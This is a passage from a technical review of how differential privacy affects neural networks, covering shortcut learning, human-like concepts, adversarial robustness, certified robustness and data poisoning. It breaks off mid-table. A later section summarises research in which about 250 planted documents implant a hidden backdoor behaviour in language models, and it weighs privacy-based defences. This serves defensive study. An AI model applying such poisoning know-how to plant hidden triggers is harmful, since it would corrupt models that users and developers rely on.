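Private training may even favour such a shortcut. A tag looks much the same in every picture, while horses appear in many poses. If the 800 untagged horses fell into 40 poses with 20 photographs each, the tag would appear in ten times as many pictures as any one pose. If the two features were equally strong, the error due to privacy would then be a tenth as large for the tag as for a pose, according to Xu and Chen's bound for two-layer networks.

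Different classifiers can find different shortcuts. Lapuschkin and colleagues also tested a deep network pretrained on other images, and it ignored the tag and responded to the horse and rider. For aeroplanes, however, the same network relied partly on the padding added to make the images square, which was mostly plain blue in those pictures. People who inspected the heatmaps for all 20 classes missed this, and the researchers found it only when they grouped the heatmaps automatically.

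### Birds on the wrong background

A model can learn that a shortcut is unreliable from the examples where the shortcut fails. In Waterbirds, a dataset for studying this problem, most birds appear on a matching background. The training set has 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water, but only 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. A network that uses only the background is right on 95% of these images.

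Zhang, Pang and Mauw (2025), in *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks*, found that ordinary networks tend to memorize the exceptions. Their attack tried to tell whether a given photograph was in the training set. At a false alarm rate of about 3%, it detected 31% of the training photographs of waterbirds on land, but only 3% of those in the least exposed group, which is no better than chance. A person can easily recognize a waterbird on land, but it is an unusual case for a network that has learned to use the background. Limiting what a learner can take from single records may therefore weaken the influence of the examples that would correct its reliance on the background.

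Zhang and colleagues also tried two remedies for shortcuts, both of which need someone to label the groups in the data. Group DRO minimizes the loss on the worst-performing group, and deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer on balanced data.

| Training method on Waterbirds | Average test accuracy | Accuracy in worst group | Waterbirds on land detected by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
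| Ordinary | 81% | 34% | 31% |
| Group DRO | 86% | 78% | 31% |
| DFR | 86% | 78% | 33% |

The remedies more than doubled accuracy in the worst-performing group, but the networks exposed their training photographs as much as before. Relying on a shortcut and depending on single records are evidently separate problems.

The same study tests DP-SGD at ε from 1 to 128. On CelebA, where the smallest group is again blond men, accuracy in the worst group rose as the privacy guarantee weakened. On Waterbirds, it showed no such trend. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the networks' starting weights, which were pretrained on ImageNet for CelebA and random for Waterbirds. Neither result suggests that stronger privacy stops a network from relying on shortcuts.

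Conversely, some evidence suggests that learning better concepts improves privacy. *The Connection between Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Privacy of ML Models* (2021) reports that methods for finding features that stay stable across several domains also make it harder to tell which records were in the training set. The remedies applied to Waterbirds had no such effect, so the benefit may depend on the method.

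A theory of ordinary training suggests another reason why privacy could prolong the use of shortcuts. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) treat learning as compression. They score a rule by the bits needed to describe it plus the bits needed to specify the labels once the rule is known. Suppose a rule about backgrounds takes 100 bits to describe and leaves 0.5 bits per label, while a rule about birds takes 10,000 bits and leaves 0.1. The background rule has the smaller total up to about 25,000 examples, and the bird rule does beyond that.

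Privacy can make a dataset only as informative as a smaller one. In the coin example, 1,000 flips at ε = 1 counted as only 228. If the same ratio applied here, the learner would need about 109,000 examples before it switched to the bird rule. Extending the ratio to private training is a conjecture, and the effect could also go the other way. Marty and colleagues point out that an unreliable cue may be more complex than the reliable one, in which case having less data protects the learner from it.

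### Patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) showed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks learn patterns too faint for people to notice. They define a feature as any function f that assigns a number f(x) to an image x, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robust if the average stays above zero when an attacker makes the most damaging permitted change to each image. A non-robust feature predicts the label on ordinary images but not on images the attacker has changed.

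Suppose photographs have 10,000 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1. In pictures of cats, a fixed pattern makes each pixel 0.01 brighter or darker, and in pictures of dogs the pattern is reversed. Each pixel also varies independently from picture to picture with a standard deviation of 0.2, so a single pixel is almost useless for telling cats from dogs. But if a network adds up every pixel's difference from its average brightness, flipping the sign where the cat pattern is darker, it gets about 100 for cats and -100 for dogs, with a standard deviation of only 20. It can therefore tell them apart almost perfectly. An attacker can reverse the network's answer by shifting every pixel by 0.02 against the pattern, a change a person would hardly notice.

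Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real photographs contain such patterns. They altered each training image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to a different class, then relabeled the image with that class. A picture of a dog might still look like a dog to a person but be labeled "cat". The researchers trained new networks on these images and tested them on unaltered, correctly labeled photographs. If the alterations were meaningless, the new networks should have learned nothing useful about real cats.

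In one version, each image got a new class chosen at random. In another, every image of a given class got the same new label, so all dogs might be labeled as cats. Visible features then pointed consistently to the wrong answer, and a network that relied on them would classify every dog in the test set as a cat.

| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
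| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, same new label for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The networks learned something that held for new photographs, even though every training label looked wrong to people.

Different networks also tend to learn the same patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the relabelled images. The architectures that were more accurate on normal photographs were also more easily fooled by adversarial examples made for the original network. A concept can therefore generalize to new data and be shared by many learners without meaning anything to people.

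Two critics found limits to the argument. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not fool other networks and cannot be used to train a network to classify normal photographs. Ilyas and colleagues accept that some adversarial examples therefore have a different cause. Gabriel Goh showed that the version with random labels leaks a little information from visible features, because the alterations can slightly strengthen features of the new class. This leak cannot explain the 43.7% accuracy in the other version, where visible features favoured wrong answers.

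Goh also noted that the formal definition includes features that only combine a useful robust feature with a useless fragile one. Ilyas and colleagues reply that networks could not have learned to classify normal photographs from such combinations. Their definition therefore covers more than the experiment demonstrates. These objections don't refute the narrower claim that some, but not all, adversarial examples exploit patterns that predict the label. In private networks, the random components that Xu and Chen describe may also cause adversarial examples.

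DP allows a network to learn a pattern that thousands of photographs share, but the noise that DP-SGD adds might still hide one this faint. One could check by training a network with DP-SGD on the images from the relabelling experiment and testing it on normal photographs. Accuracy well above chance would show that the network had learned the invisible patterns despite the noise.

### How researchers measure likeness to people

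One common test uses odd-one-out judgements, in which a person sees three images and picks the one that differs most from the other two. There is no correct answer. *An Analysis of Human Alignment of Latent Diffusion Models* (2024) describes the THINGS data, which contain 4.70 million such responses from 12,340 people about images of 1,854 objects.

To get a network's choice, researchers measure the cosine similarity between its internal representations of each pair of images. If the similarity is 0.8 for a wolf and a husky, 0.5 for the husky and a sled, and 0.3 for the wolf and the sled, then the sled is the odd one out. Odd-one-out accuracy is the share of cases in which the network's choice matches the person's, and guessing gives 33%.

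The highest possible score is below 100% because people disagree, but a model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. If 70% of people pick the sled and 30% the wolf, two people chosen at random agree 58% of the time. A model that always picks the sled agrees with a randomly chosen person 70% of the time.

Another test checks whether networks and people make errors on the same images. Two observers who are each right on 80% of images would, by chance, both be right or both be wrong on 68% of them. Error consistency measures how far their agreement exceeds this level, as a fraction of the largest possible excess. If they are both right or both wrong on 84% of the images, their error consistency is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. A network with human-like accuracy can score near zero if it fails on different images from those people find hard.

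Researchers also use images whose shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Shape bias is the share of answers that match the shape, out of those that match either the shape or the texture. According to *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025), networks typically score between 0.2 and 0.4, while children aged four to six choose the shape 88% of the time.

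Researchers can use brain imaging to compare people with a network without relying on what people say or choose. They record brain responses to a set of images, find which images produce similar responses, and check whether the same images have similar representations in the network.

These measures can give conflicting results. A network might group objects much as people do and still recognize each one by its texture. Drawing conclusions about shared concepts from a single score is therefore risky.

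### What makes networks more human-like

Ordinary networks already contain some of the information that people use, but give it the wrong weight. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) fitted a linear transformation that stretches some directions in a network's representations and shrinks others, so that the representations better predicted people's odd-one-out choices. The transformation also substantially improved agreement with people on images not used in the fitting, and on two other sets of human similarity judgements.

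Fine-tuning can do more than reweight existing features. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) fine-tuned vision models on AligNet, a large set of similarity judgements from a teacher model that imitates people. In one of three odd-one-out tests, the fine-tuned models were 65.7% to 68.6% accurate, while people agreed with each other 61.9% of the time. The model that improved the most had started at about 35%, barely above chance. In another test, the fine-tuned models reached 93% to 94%, while people agreed 89% of the time.

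Training that resembles human experience can also bring a network's concepts closer to people's, even without human judgements. The 2025 study of a "visual diet" arranged training to follow how human vision develops from infancy. A ResNet-50, a standard type of network, trained this way had a shape bias close to human levels on every dataset tried, well above otherwise similar networks and all the other models in the comparison.

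Language may contribute too. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) compared models with ten people on images where shape and texture conflict, and found that vision-language models made errors more like people's than models trained on ImageNet did. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) reviews a 2021 test of 52 networks. Networks trained on images with text, and those trained to resist adversarial examples, relied more on shape than earlier networks, but still much less than people. The review also cites evidence that altering training images in varied ways increases shape bias.

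Most of these methods add information about people or about how people see, and none works by limiting the influence of single records. One experiment in the 2023 review suggests why the added information may be necessary. Malhotra and colleagues taught people and networks to sort unfamiliar objects whose texture predicted the category better than their shape did. The networks used texture, while people continued to use shape. People's concepts thus depend partly on tendencies they had before seeing the examples, and a learner that extracts only what the examples share may not learn those concepts, even if it ignores everything else in the examples.

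### The closest evidence on private networks

No published study appears to have applied any of these measures of human likeness to privately trained networks, but several come close. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* compared private and ordinary networks trained to recognize tuberculosis and pneumonia in chest X-rays. Their first layers represented the images almost identically, but their later layers diverged. For one architecture at ε = 1, similarity fell from 0.92 in the first group of layers to 0.46 in the last. Early layers usually detect simple patterns such as edges, so privacy seems to have changed mainly the more abstract features.

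The study also compared maps of the pixels that mattered for each diagnosis, using only X-rays on which the private and ordinary networks gave the same answer. The average correlation between the maps never exceeded 0.32, although most of the private networks were almost as accurate as the ordinary ones. These correlations do not show which network relied on features closer to those a doctor would use. Two ordinary networks that start from different random weights might also produce different maps.

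The same paper cites a more relevant finding by Lucieri and colleagues from 2023, also on medical images. They took concepts that people had defined and trained a simple classifier to detect each one from a network's activations. Private training lowered the average accuracy of these classifiers and made it more variable. This is evidence against the idea that privacy makes human concepts easier to find, though some of the loss could be because private networks often perform worse in general.

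*When Differential Privacy Meets Interpretability* (2021) examined networks that distinguish cats from dogs. As ε rose, weakening privacy, heatmaps scored higher on how well they captured the evidence behind an answer. Under one form of noise, the network at ε = 0.5 was too private to show any relevant features. However, the scores depend on the network's confidence, not on human judgement.

### An experiment that would decide the question

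A direct test would be to train private and ordinary networks on the same images and compare both with people. All the networks would have to start from random weights, because public pretraining would supply most of the features without limiting the influence of any single record.

Private networks trained from scratch used to be too weak for a useful comparison, but they have improved. In *Differentially Private Representation Learning via Image Captioning*, Sander, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained a network to caption 233 million images at ε = 8. A linear classifier on its features reached 65.8% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 56.5% for the previous best private features. They have released their code. Captions contain human descriptions, which may themselves make a network more human-like, so the non-private network used for comparison should learn from the same captions.

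The two kinds of network should also be equally accurate. Otherwise, a lower likeness score for the private network might only mean that it had learned less. Researchers could match the accuracies by stopping the ordinary network's training early or by training it on fewer images. Ideally they would try both, since each may affect the features differently. DP-SGD cannot use batch normalization, a common technique that mixes information between records, so the ordinary network should do without it too. Both networks should be trained on the same altered copies of each image, because these can increase shape bias on their own.

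The experiment should cover several values of ε, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, with at least five random seeds for each, because differences between training runs could easily be larger than the chance variation in the human data. With 100,000 odd-one-out judgements, that variation gives a network's accuracy a standard error of at most about 0.16 percentage points, ignoring differences between people and between images.

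DP-SGD adds noise as well as limiting each record's influence, and the noise may separately change a network's concepts, so a further control is needed. *Implicit Bias in Noisy-SGD* studied training with added noise but no clipping. Large batches reduced performance there as they do in DP-SGD, which suggests that clipping does not cause the drop. Networks trained with noise alone have no formal limit on the influence of one record, so comparing them with private networks would help to separate the effect of insensitivity from that of noise. Training with clipping but no noise would complete the comparison.

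Noise without clipping may still reduce memorization, so researchers should estimate memorization scores for every network. If insensitivity to single records makes learned concepts more like people's, the resemblance should increase as these scores fall, whichever method lowered them. Private networks should then agree with people more than ordinary networks of equal accuracy do, and the difference should grow as ε decreases. If networks trained with noise alone showed the same gain in agreement while memorizing more than private networks, the noise would be the better explanation.

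The training images should also include a planted shortcut, such as a tag on a fifth of the horse photographs. Without one, a private network could closely match people's judgments on clean photographs, and nobody would notice if it still classified a tagged car as a horse.

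## Are privately trained models harder to fool with altered inputs?

Differential privacy limits how much one training record can change a model, but not how much the model's answer can change when an attacker slightly alters an input to create an adversarial example. So only experiments can show whether privately trained models are harder to fool.

### A private learner for a fragile rule

Parity shows how far apart the two properties can be. Flipping any one of the bits that the rule counts reverses its answer, yet the private learner that Kasiviswanathan and colleagues constructed can learn it with ε = 1 and δ = 0, a stronger guarantee than most private networks have. (The reversed answer is correct, so this is not a true adversarial example.)

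Each labelled example gives an equation about which bits the rule uses, and the ordinary method solves all the equations together. The private learner first returns no answer with probability one half, regardless of the data. Otherwise it keeps each example with probability ε/4, solves the equations for those it kept, and picks at random among the rules that fit. If no rule fits, it returns no answer.

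Keeping one more example leaves the set of rules that fit the kept examples unchanged, halves it or, if the example contradicts the others, empties it. The probability of any particular rule can therefore at most double. At ε = 1 the learner keeps each example with probability 1/4, so changing one example alters the probability of a rule by at most a factor of (1 + 1/4)/(1 − 1/4), or about 1.67, which is below the 2.72 that differential privacy allows at this ε. A contradictory example could be detected because it makes the learner fail, so the learner is designed to fail half the time regardless of the data.

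For inputs of 100 bits, one run of the procedure on about 59,000 examples has at least a 49% chance of finding a rule that is wrong on at most 1% of new inputs. Repeating the procedure raises this chance but takes more examples.

### Tests on handwritten digits

In *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets (2020) trained the same small network on MNIST with and without DP-SGD. The private version had an ε below 5 and correctly classified 96.5% of unaltered digits, compared with 99.1% for the ordinary one.

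One attack, the fast gradient sign method, shifts every pixel once, in whichever direction increases the network's loss. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a shift of 0.12 widened the accuracy gap between the two networks from 2.6 points to 15.4. A stronger attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many small steps and keeps the total change to each pixel within a limit. The table gives accuracy after 40 steps.

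| Largest change to a pixel | Ordinary network | Private network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 96.5% |
| 0.1 | 80.4% | 60.9% |
| 0.2 | 10.2% | 4.4% |
| 0.3 | 1.0% | 0.2% |

The gap closes again at 0.3 only because both networks fail almost completely.

Tursynbek and colleagues also estimated how far each test image lies from the nearest point where the network's answer changes. On average, this distance was about 15% shorter for the private network. On CIFAR-10 it was about 11% shorter, but the private network was 11 percentage points less accurate to begin with.

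Corruption without an attacker also widened the accuracy gap on average, and a few kinds widened it far more than the attacks did. On a version of MNIST with 31 common kinds of corruption, the ordinary network averaged 90.7% accuracy and the private one 74.7%. On brightened digits, the ordinary network scored 96.7% and the private one 27.6%. People can still read these digits, so the private network had evidently learned something other than the shapes people use to recognize them.

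The one exception came when Tursynbek and colleagues raised the clipping limit well above its usual value. The private network's accuracy then stopped falling as the attack grew stronger, and it settled at a higher level when the limit was higher. They took this as a sign that privacy and robustness need not conflict.

### Robustness that was not there

The exception probably has a less favourable explanation, gradient masking, according to *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger, 2021). Attacks such as PGD use the network's gradients to decide how to change the image. If those gradients are mostly zero or numerically unstable, the attack fails even though small harmful changes exist.

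To detect gradient masking, Boenisch and colleagues ran two more attacks on MNIST networks. The boundary attack uses only the network's answers, so masking cannot stop it. The Carlini and Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that fools the network. The table measures each change by its length, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

| Training | Change needed, first network | Change needed, second network | Success of boundary attack at length 1, second network |
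|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.21 | 1.20 | 19% |
| σ = 1.3, C = 1 | 1.06 | 1.37 | 22% |
| σ = 1.3, C = 10 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 87% |
| σ = 2, C = 10 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 98% |
| σ = 3, C = 10 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 94% |

When the second network was trained with σ = 2 and C = 10, the boundary attack fooled it 98% of the time. It looked robust under PGD, which stalled after about ten steps and never succeeded on all the images. More of its gradients were zero than in the ordinary network, and the nonzero ones ranged up to 20 times as high.

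Boenisch and colleagues give no values of ε, but two rows of the table can be compared at equal privacy. The noise in DP-SGD is proportional to the clipping limit C, so the privacy guarantee depends on σ and not on C. The two rows with σ = 1.3 therefore have the same ε, yet fooling the second network took a change three times as large with C = 1 as with C = 10. The change needed with C = 1 was also larger than the change needed to fool the ordinary network.

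They also tested adversarial examples made for one network on others. Examples made for private networks with low clipping limits fooled other private networks more often than examples made for the ordinary network did, so private networks seem to share some weaknesses. In Xu and Chen's theory, adversarial examples come from random components that privacy noise leaves in the weights. This does not easily explain the shared weaknesses, since each training run draws its own noise. The networks in this comparison had the same architecture and data, which may be enough to explain them.

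### The same ε with different settings

Zhang and Bu (2022), in *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models*, argued that earlier researchers had used unsuitable settings. Zhang and Bu took a network pretrained on ImageNet without labels and trained a linear classifier on its features for CIFAR-10, at ε = 2. They attacked the classifier with PGD, changing each pixel's brightness by at most 2/255 of its range.

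| Training | Learning rate | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy, altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 1/512 | 83.4% | 73.4% |
| Private | 1/64 | 89.5% | 81.0% |
| Private | 1/8 | 92.5% | 72.8% |
| Private | 1/2 | 92.7% | 27.0% |
| Ordinary | 1/16 | 94.3% | 79.6% |
| Ordinary | 1/2 | 94.6% | 55.9% |
| Ordinary | 2 | 94.2% | 41.8% |

All the private classifiers have the same privacy guarantee. The learning rate that gives the best accuracy on unaltered images is 1/2 for both private and ordinary training, and at that rate the private classifier is much easier to fool, with 27% accuracy on altered images against 56%. If the learning rate is chosen for robustness instead, the private classifier is slightly more accurate on altered images (81.0% against 79.6%), though about five points less accurate on unaltered ones. With changes of up to 4/255, its lead is larger, at 69% against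 54%. The journal version, Bu and Zhang (2023), highlights this comparison.

High learning rates also hurt the ordinary classifier, so privacy noise cannot be the only cause of the drop. Tursynbek and colleagues used the same learning rate for private and ordinary training on MNIST, which may have suited one better than the other.

Zhang and Bu attribute the private classifier's advantage to clipping. A simplified version of their model has two classes of points on a line. The narrow class is centred on −1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the wide class on 1 with a standard deviation of 0.8. The most accurate boundary is at −0.50, close to the narrow class, and gives an error of 1.8%. But if an attacker can move every point by 0.3, more of the narrow class crosses this boundary and the error rises to 11%. Moving the boundary to −0.29 lowers the error under attack to 6% but raises the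 error without an attack to 2.7%.

In ordinary training, badly classified points from the wide class have large gradients and pull the boundary toward the narrow class. Clipping limits this pull, so the boundary ends up further from the narrow class and the classifier is harder to attack. The argument relies only on clipping, which gives no DP guarantee by itself, so it doesn't depend on noise or privacy. Zhang and Bu prove the result only for linear classifiers in which training adjusts nothing but the position of the boundary.

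The favourable result also depends on pretraining without privacy. Xu and Chen's private network, trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 at ε = 3, was right only 3% of the time under PGD with changes of up to 4/255. Zhang and Bu's classifier, whose features all came from such pretraining, was right 69% of the time at ε = 2 under an attack of the same size. Different settings may explain part of this difference.

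Zhang and Bu also tested small networks trained from scratch, and found no ordinary one that was both more accurate and more robust than all the private ones. On CelebA, they fine-tuned larger networks without searching for robust settings, and they describe the private networks as almost as robust as ordinary ones. For one architecture, however, changes of up to 2/255 reduced both kinds to about 1% accuracy in recognizing a smile.

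The experiments therefore agree more than the papers' titles suggest. DP alone makes a network neither fragile nor robust, because networks with the same ε can differ enormously in how easily an attacker fools them.

### Later evidence

The 2025 review *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* still concludes that networks trained with DP-SGD tend to be less robust than the same networks trained without it. It attributes this to clipping and noise, which slow learning and so leave less smooth boundaries between classes. As an example, it cites a rise in attack success from 19% to 95%. These figures match the results of a boundary attack that Boenisch and colleagues ran on a network whose settings they chose to show gradient masking, so the example is extreme.

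*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (Torp, Smith and Breuer, 2026) suggests that another kind of privacy can make networks easier to fool. The paper studies attacks that reconstruct faces from a face recognition network. The attacker searches for images that the network confidently assigns to one person, and a separate network judges whether they resemble that person.

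Reconstruction succeeded 88% of the time against an undefended network and 19% of the time against one with the strongest general-purpose defence. But when an attacker changed each pixel by at most 0.0005, the undefended network was still right 90% of the time, while the defended one was almost never right. Across several such defences, architectures and datasets, accuracy on altered inputs predicted reconstruction success with an R² of about 0.95.

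Torp and colleagues attribute this to patterns that predict the label but people cannot see. A network that relies on these patterns contains little that an attacker could turn into a recognizable face, and tiny changes to an image can disturb the patterns. To test this explanation, they trained networks to use such patterns, and the success rate of reconstructions fell from 84% to 6.5%.

At first, the tradeoff between privacy and robustness did not hold for defences that block the attacker's gradients. As with gradient masking, a weak attack had made these defences look better than they were. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) adapted the attacks to the defences and judged the reconstructions with a more robust network. The tradeoff then extended to defences left out of the original fit, with a pseudo-R² of 0.74.

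None of these defences is DP. A reconstructed face shows what many photographs of one person have in common, and DP for single photographs still allows a network to learn those common features. A network's dependence on single records also seems to matter little for these attacks, which failed to produce good likenesses when Torp and colleagues trained networks to memorize randomly shuffled labels. The trade-off is therefore about which shared features a network uses, and it does not show that DP makes a network fragile.

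### Pixels as records

Applying the mathematics of DP to the input itself can protect against altered inputs. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) treats an image as a database and its pixels as the records. Its method, PixelDP, adds noise while the network classifies an image, so a small change to the image barely changes the probabilities of the possible outputs.

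The network gives each label a score between 0 and 1, and PixelDP averages the scores over the noise. If the noise satisfies DP for changes up to a certain size, such a change can lower a label's average score by at most a factor of e^ε, or raise it by at most the same factor, ignoring δ. The top label therefore stays on top if its score is more than e^(2ε) times the runner-up's. When δ is positive, the condition is

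top score > e^(2ε) · runner-up's score + (1 + e^ε) · δ.

Suppose that ε = 0.5 and δ = 0, and that a picture gets an average score of 0.75 for "stop sign" and 0.20 for "yield sign". An attacker can lower the first score to no less than 0.455 and raise the second to no more than 0.330, so the answer cannot change. For changes twice as large, group privacy gives ε = 1. A guarantee would then require the top score to be about 7.4 times the runner-up's, but it is only 3.75 times as large.

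PixelDP adds noise to the image or after an early layer of the network. The amount of noise depends on how much the layers before it can magnify a change in the image. The later layers need no separate analysis because of differential privacy's post-processing property. The network classifies the image many times with fresh noise and averages the results, using a statistical margin to allow for error in the estimated averages.

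PixelDP was the first method to give guarantees against altered inputs for a large network on ImageNet. But its guarantee doesn't cover training records, so a network with PixelDP could have memorized them all.

### A certified radius

Cohen and colleagues improved on this calculation in 2019 with a tight bound for randomized smoothing, in which a classifier labels many noisy copies of an image and the most common label wins. Wu, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues (2023), in *Augment then Smooth*, give the formula. If the noise has standard deviation σ, and the two most common labels have probabilities p_A and p_B, no change shorter than

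r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the result. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve.

If σ = 0.25 and 90% of the copies are labelled "cat" and 10% "dog", then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so r = 0.32. In the worst case, the boundary between the labels is flat and at right angles to the attacker's change. For 90% of the copies to fall on the "cat" side, the image must then be 1.28 standard deviations, or 0.32, from the boundary, so moving it 0.32 towards the boundary makes the vote a tie.

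With the usual DP calculation for Gaussian noise, PixelDP's condition certifies a radius of only about 0.10 for the same noise and votes. More noise can give a larger radius, but only if the classifier still recognizes the noisier copies.

A radius of 0.32 lets an attacker change one colour value of one pixel by almost a third of its range. If the attacker instead spreads the change evenly over all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, each value can change by only about 1.5 of its 255 steps.

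A certificate also does not show that the classifier uses features people can see. In the earlier example, a classifier told cats from dogs by a faint pattern that shifted each of 10,000 pixels by 0.01. A typical cat picture is a distance of 1 from the boundary, since 0.01 · √10,000 = 1. With σ = 0.25, over 99.99% of its noisy copies would get the right label, and the certified radius would be almost 1. The nearly invisible attack in that example shifts every pixel by 0.02, a change of length 2, so it falls outside the radius.

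### Both guarantees at once

A designer may want to limit the effect of both training records and altered inputs on the same model. Smoothing a finished private network does not weaken its privacy guarantee, because smoothing only uses the network after training. But Wu and colleagues found that standard private training does not give strong robustness certificates. Smoothing requires a network that recognizes noisy images, so training on noisy copies helps, but each copy could reveal more about the original.

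DP-CERT adds noise to copies of each record and uses De and colleagues' technique of averaging a record's gradients over its altered copies before clipping, so ε does not increase. If the algorithm clipped each gradient separately and added them up, a record and its four copies could together contribute 5C to a step, instead of the clipping limit C.

The privacy guarantee for the training records comes from noise added to the gradients, while the guarantee for the classifier's answers comes from separate noise added to the images. On CIFAR-10, DP-CERT achieved up to 2.5 times the certified accuracy of the leading earlier method at the same privacy guarantee. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with a certificate of a given radius. Comparing individual images, Wu and colleagues found larger radii where the network's output changed more slowly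 with its input.

Earlier attempts were more complicated. *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning* (2019) uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its input, to reconstruct the training images privately before a classifier learns from them. It combines this with adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify altered images correctly.

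Adversarial training on its own can weaken privacy, because it keeps the network's predictions stable around each training image, which gives that image more influence. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* cites a test of six common defences against adversarial examples, all of which made it easier to tell which records were in the training set. Combining adversarial training with DP appears to avoid this. *Differentially Private and Adversarially Robust Machine Learning* (2024) reports privacy protection comparable to that of networks trained with DP alone. However, the combination takes a lot of computation, because DP-SGD needs a separate gradient for every record and adversarial training needs altered versions of each one.

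*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) uses the mathematics of DP to prove robustness against an attacker who can both plant records in the training data and alter the images given to the trained network. Its experiments with DP-SGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10 start from a network pretrained on ImageNet, so they do not test whether features learned privately from scratch can support such a guarantee.

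## What happens when many records act together?

An attacker who can poison a training set with one planted record can often plant hundreds. With 250 planted documents and ε = 0.01 per document, group privacy limits the change in any outcome's probability to a factor of e^(250 × 0.01), or about 12. That could raise a probability of 0.1% to at most 1.2%, and a probability of 5% to at most 61%. At ε = 2 per document, the factor is e^500, a number with 218 digits, so the guarantee provides no meaningful limit.

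The result also depends on what counts as a record. VaultGemma's records are sequences of 1,024 tokens, so a longer document spans at least two. If each of the 250 documents spans two sequences, 500 records change, and at ε = 0.01 the factor rises from 12 to 148.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, while 100 were too few. The largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest but needed no more planted documents. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

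The number of planted documents mattered, not their share of the data. The group bound also depends only on the number, so it does not weaken as a dataset grows. But ε for language models is far above 0.01. In VaultGemma's training, at ε ≤ 2, about 50 sequences would have matched the accumulated noise in one direction if their gradients had always pointed that way at the maximum length clipping allows, and 250 would have exceeded it fivefold. Real gradients rarely line up so well, but the noise might still not have hidden 250 planted sequences.

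DP gives a more useful guarantee for an answer that has a clear majority. Suppose 90% of possible training runs label an image "cat" and 10% label it "dog", and the designer uses the majority's answer. To change that answer, planted records must raise the share for "dog" fivefold, to 50%. With δ = 0, this takes at least 161 records at ε = 0.01, 17 at ε = 0.1 and two at ε = 1. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* refines this kind of calculation by using the smallest δ for every ε instead of a single pair of ε and δ. It also treats added and deleted records separately, which provably gives stronger guarantees.

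### Why defences often do better than the bound

*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) expresses the bound in terms of an attacker's cost, which measures how far the trained model is from what the attacker wants. If the cost is never negative and δ = 0, changing k records can reduce its expected value by at most a factor of e^(kε). Cutting the expected cost to a tenth therefore takes at least 24 records at ε = 0.1 and at least three at ε = 1.

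Ma and colleagues also attacked simple private models. In one test at ε = 0.1, with 317 artificial data points, the attacker tried to move a model's weights to chosen values. The attack cost was 3.43 with ten points changed and still 1.20 with all 317 changed, although the bound would allow it to fall almost to zero. They suggest that this gap exists because the bound uses only the definition of DP, not the workings of the particular learner, and because their attacks may not be the best possible. The privacy noise also adds to the cost by keeping the weights from landing exactly on the target.

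Attackers defeated private models by changing enough records. On data from 310 orthopaedic patients, again at ε = 0.1, a private model tended to classify a cluster of ten abnormal cases as normal when attackers could change up to 100 records.

In DP-SGD, clipping can protect a model even when ε is too large to guarantee anything. Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, found that the gradients of planted records tend to be longer than those of clean records and to point in different directions. Clipping limits their length, and noise obscures the difference in direction. In their tests, DP-SGD halved the damage from randomly flipped labels and stopped targeted attacks that used a single planted record. Targeted attacks that used several planted records needed more of them to succeed. DP-SGD had these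 benefits even at settings with no meaningful privacy guarantee. It did little against one strong attack, which Hong and colleagues consider unrealistic.

Jagielski and Oprea, in *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?*, argue that DP is not the defence, and that robust learning algorithms explain much of DP's success. *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (2023) also notes that Hong and colleagues, unlike Ma and colleagues, did not base their defence on the privacy guarantee. The protection that clipping provides may also be fragile. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020) reports that clipping makes many attacks much less effective, but it also designs an attack that takes clipping into account.

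In a newer test, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (*Amulet*, 2025) fine-tuned a language model with three billion weights to classify the sentiment of 67,349 short texts, some of which they had planted. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

| Planted records | Ordinary fine-tuning | DP-SGD, ε = 8 | DP-SGD, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
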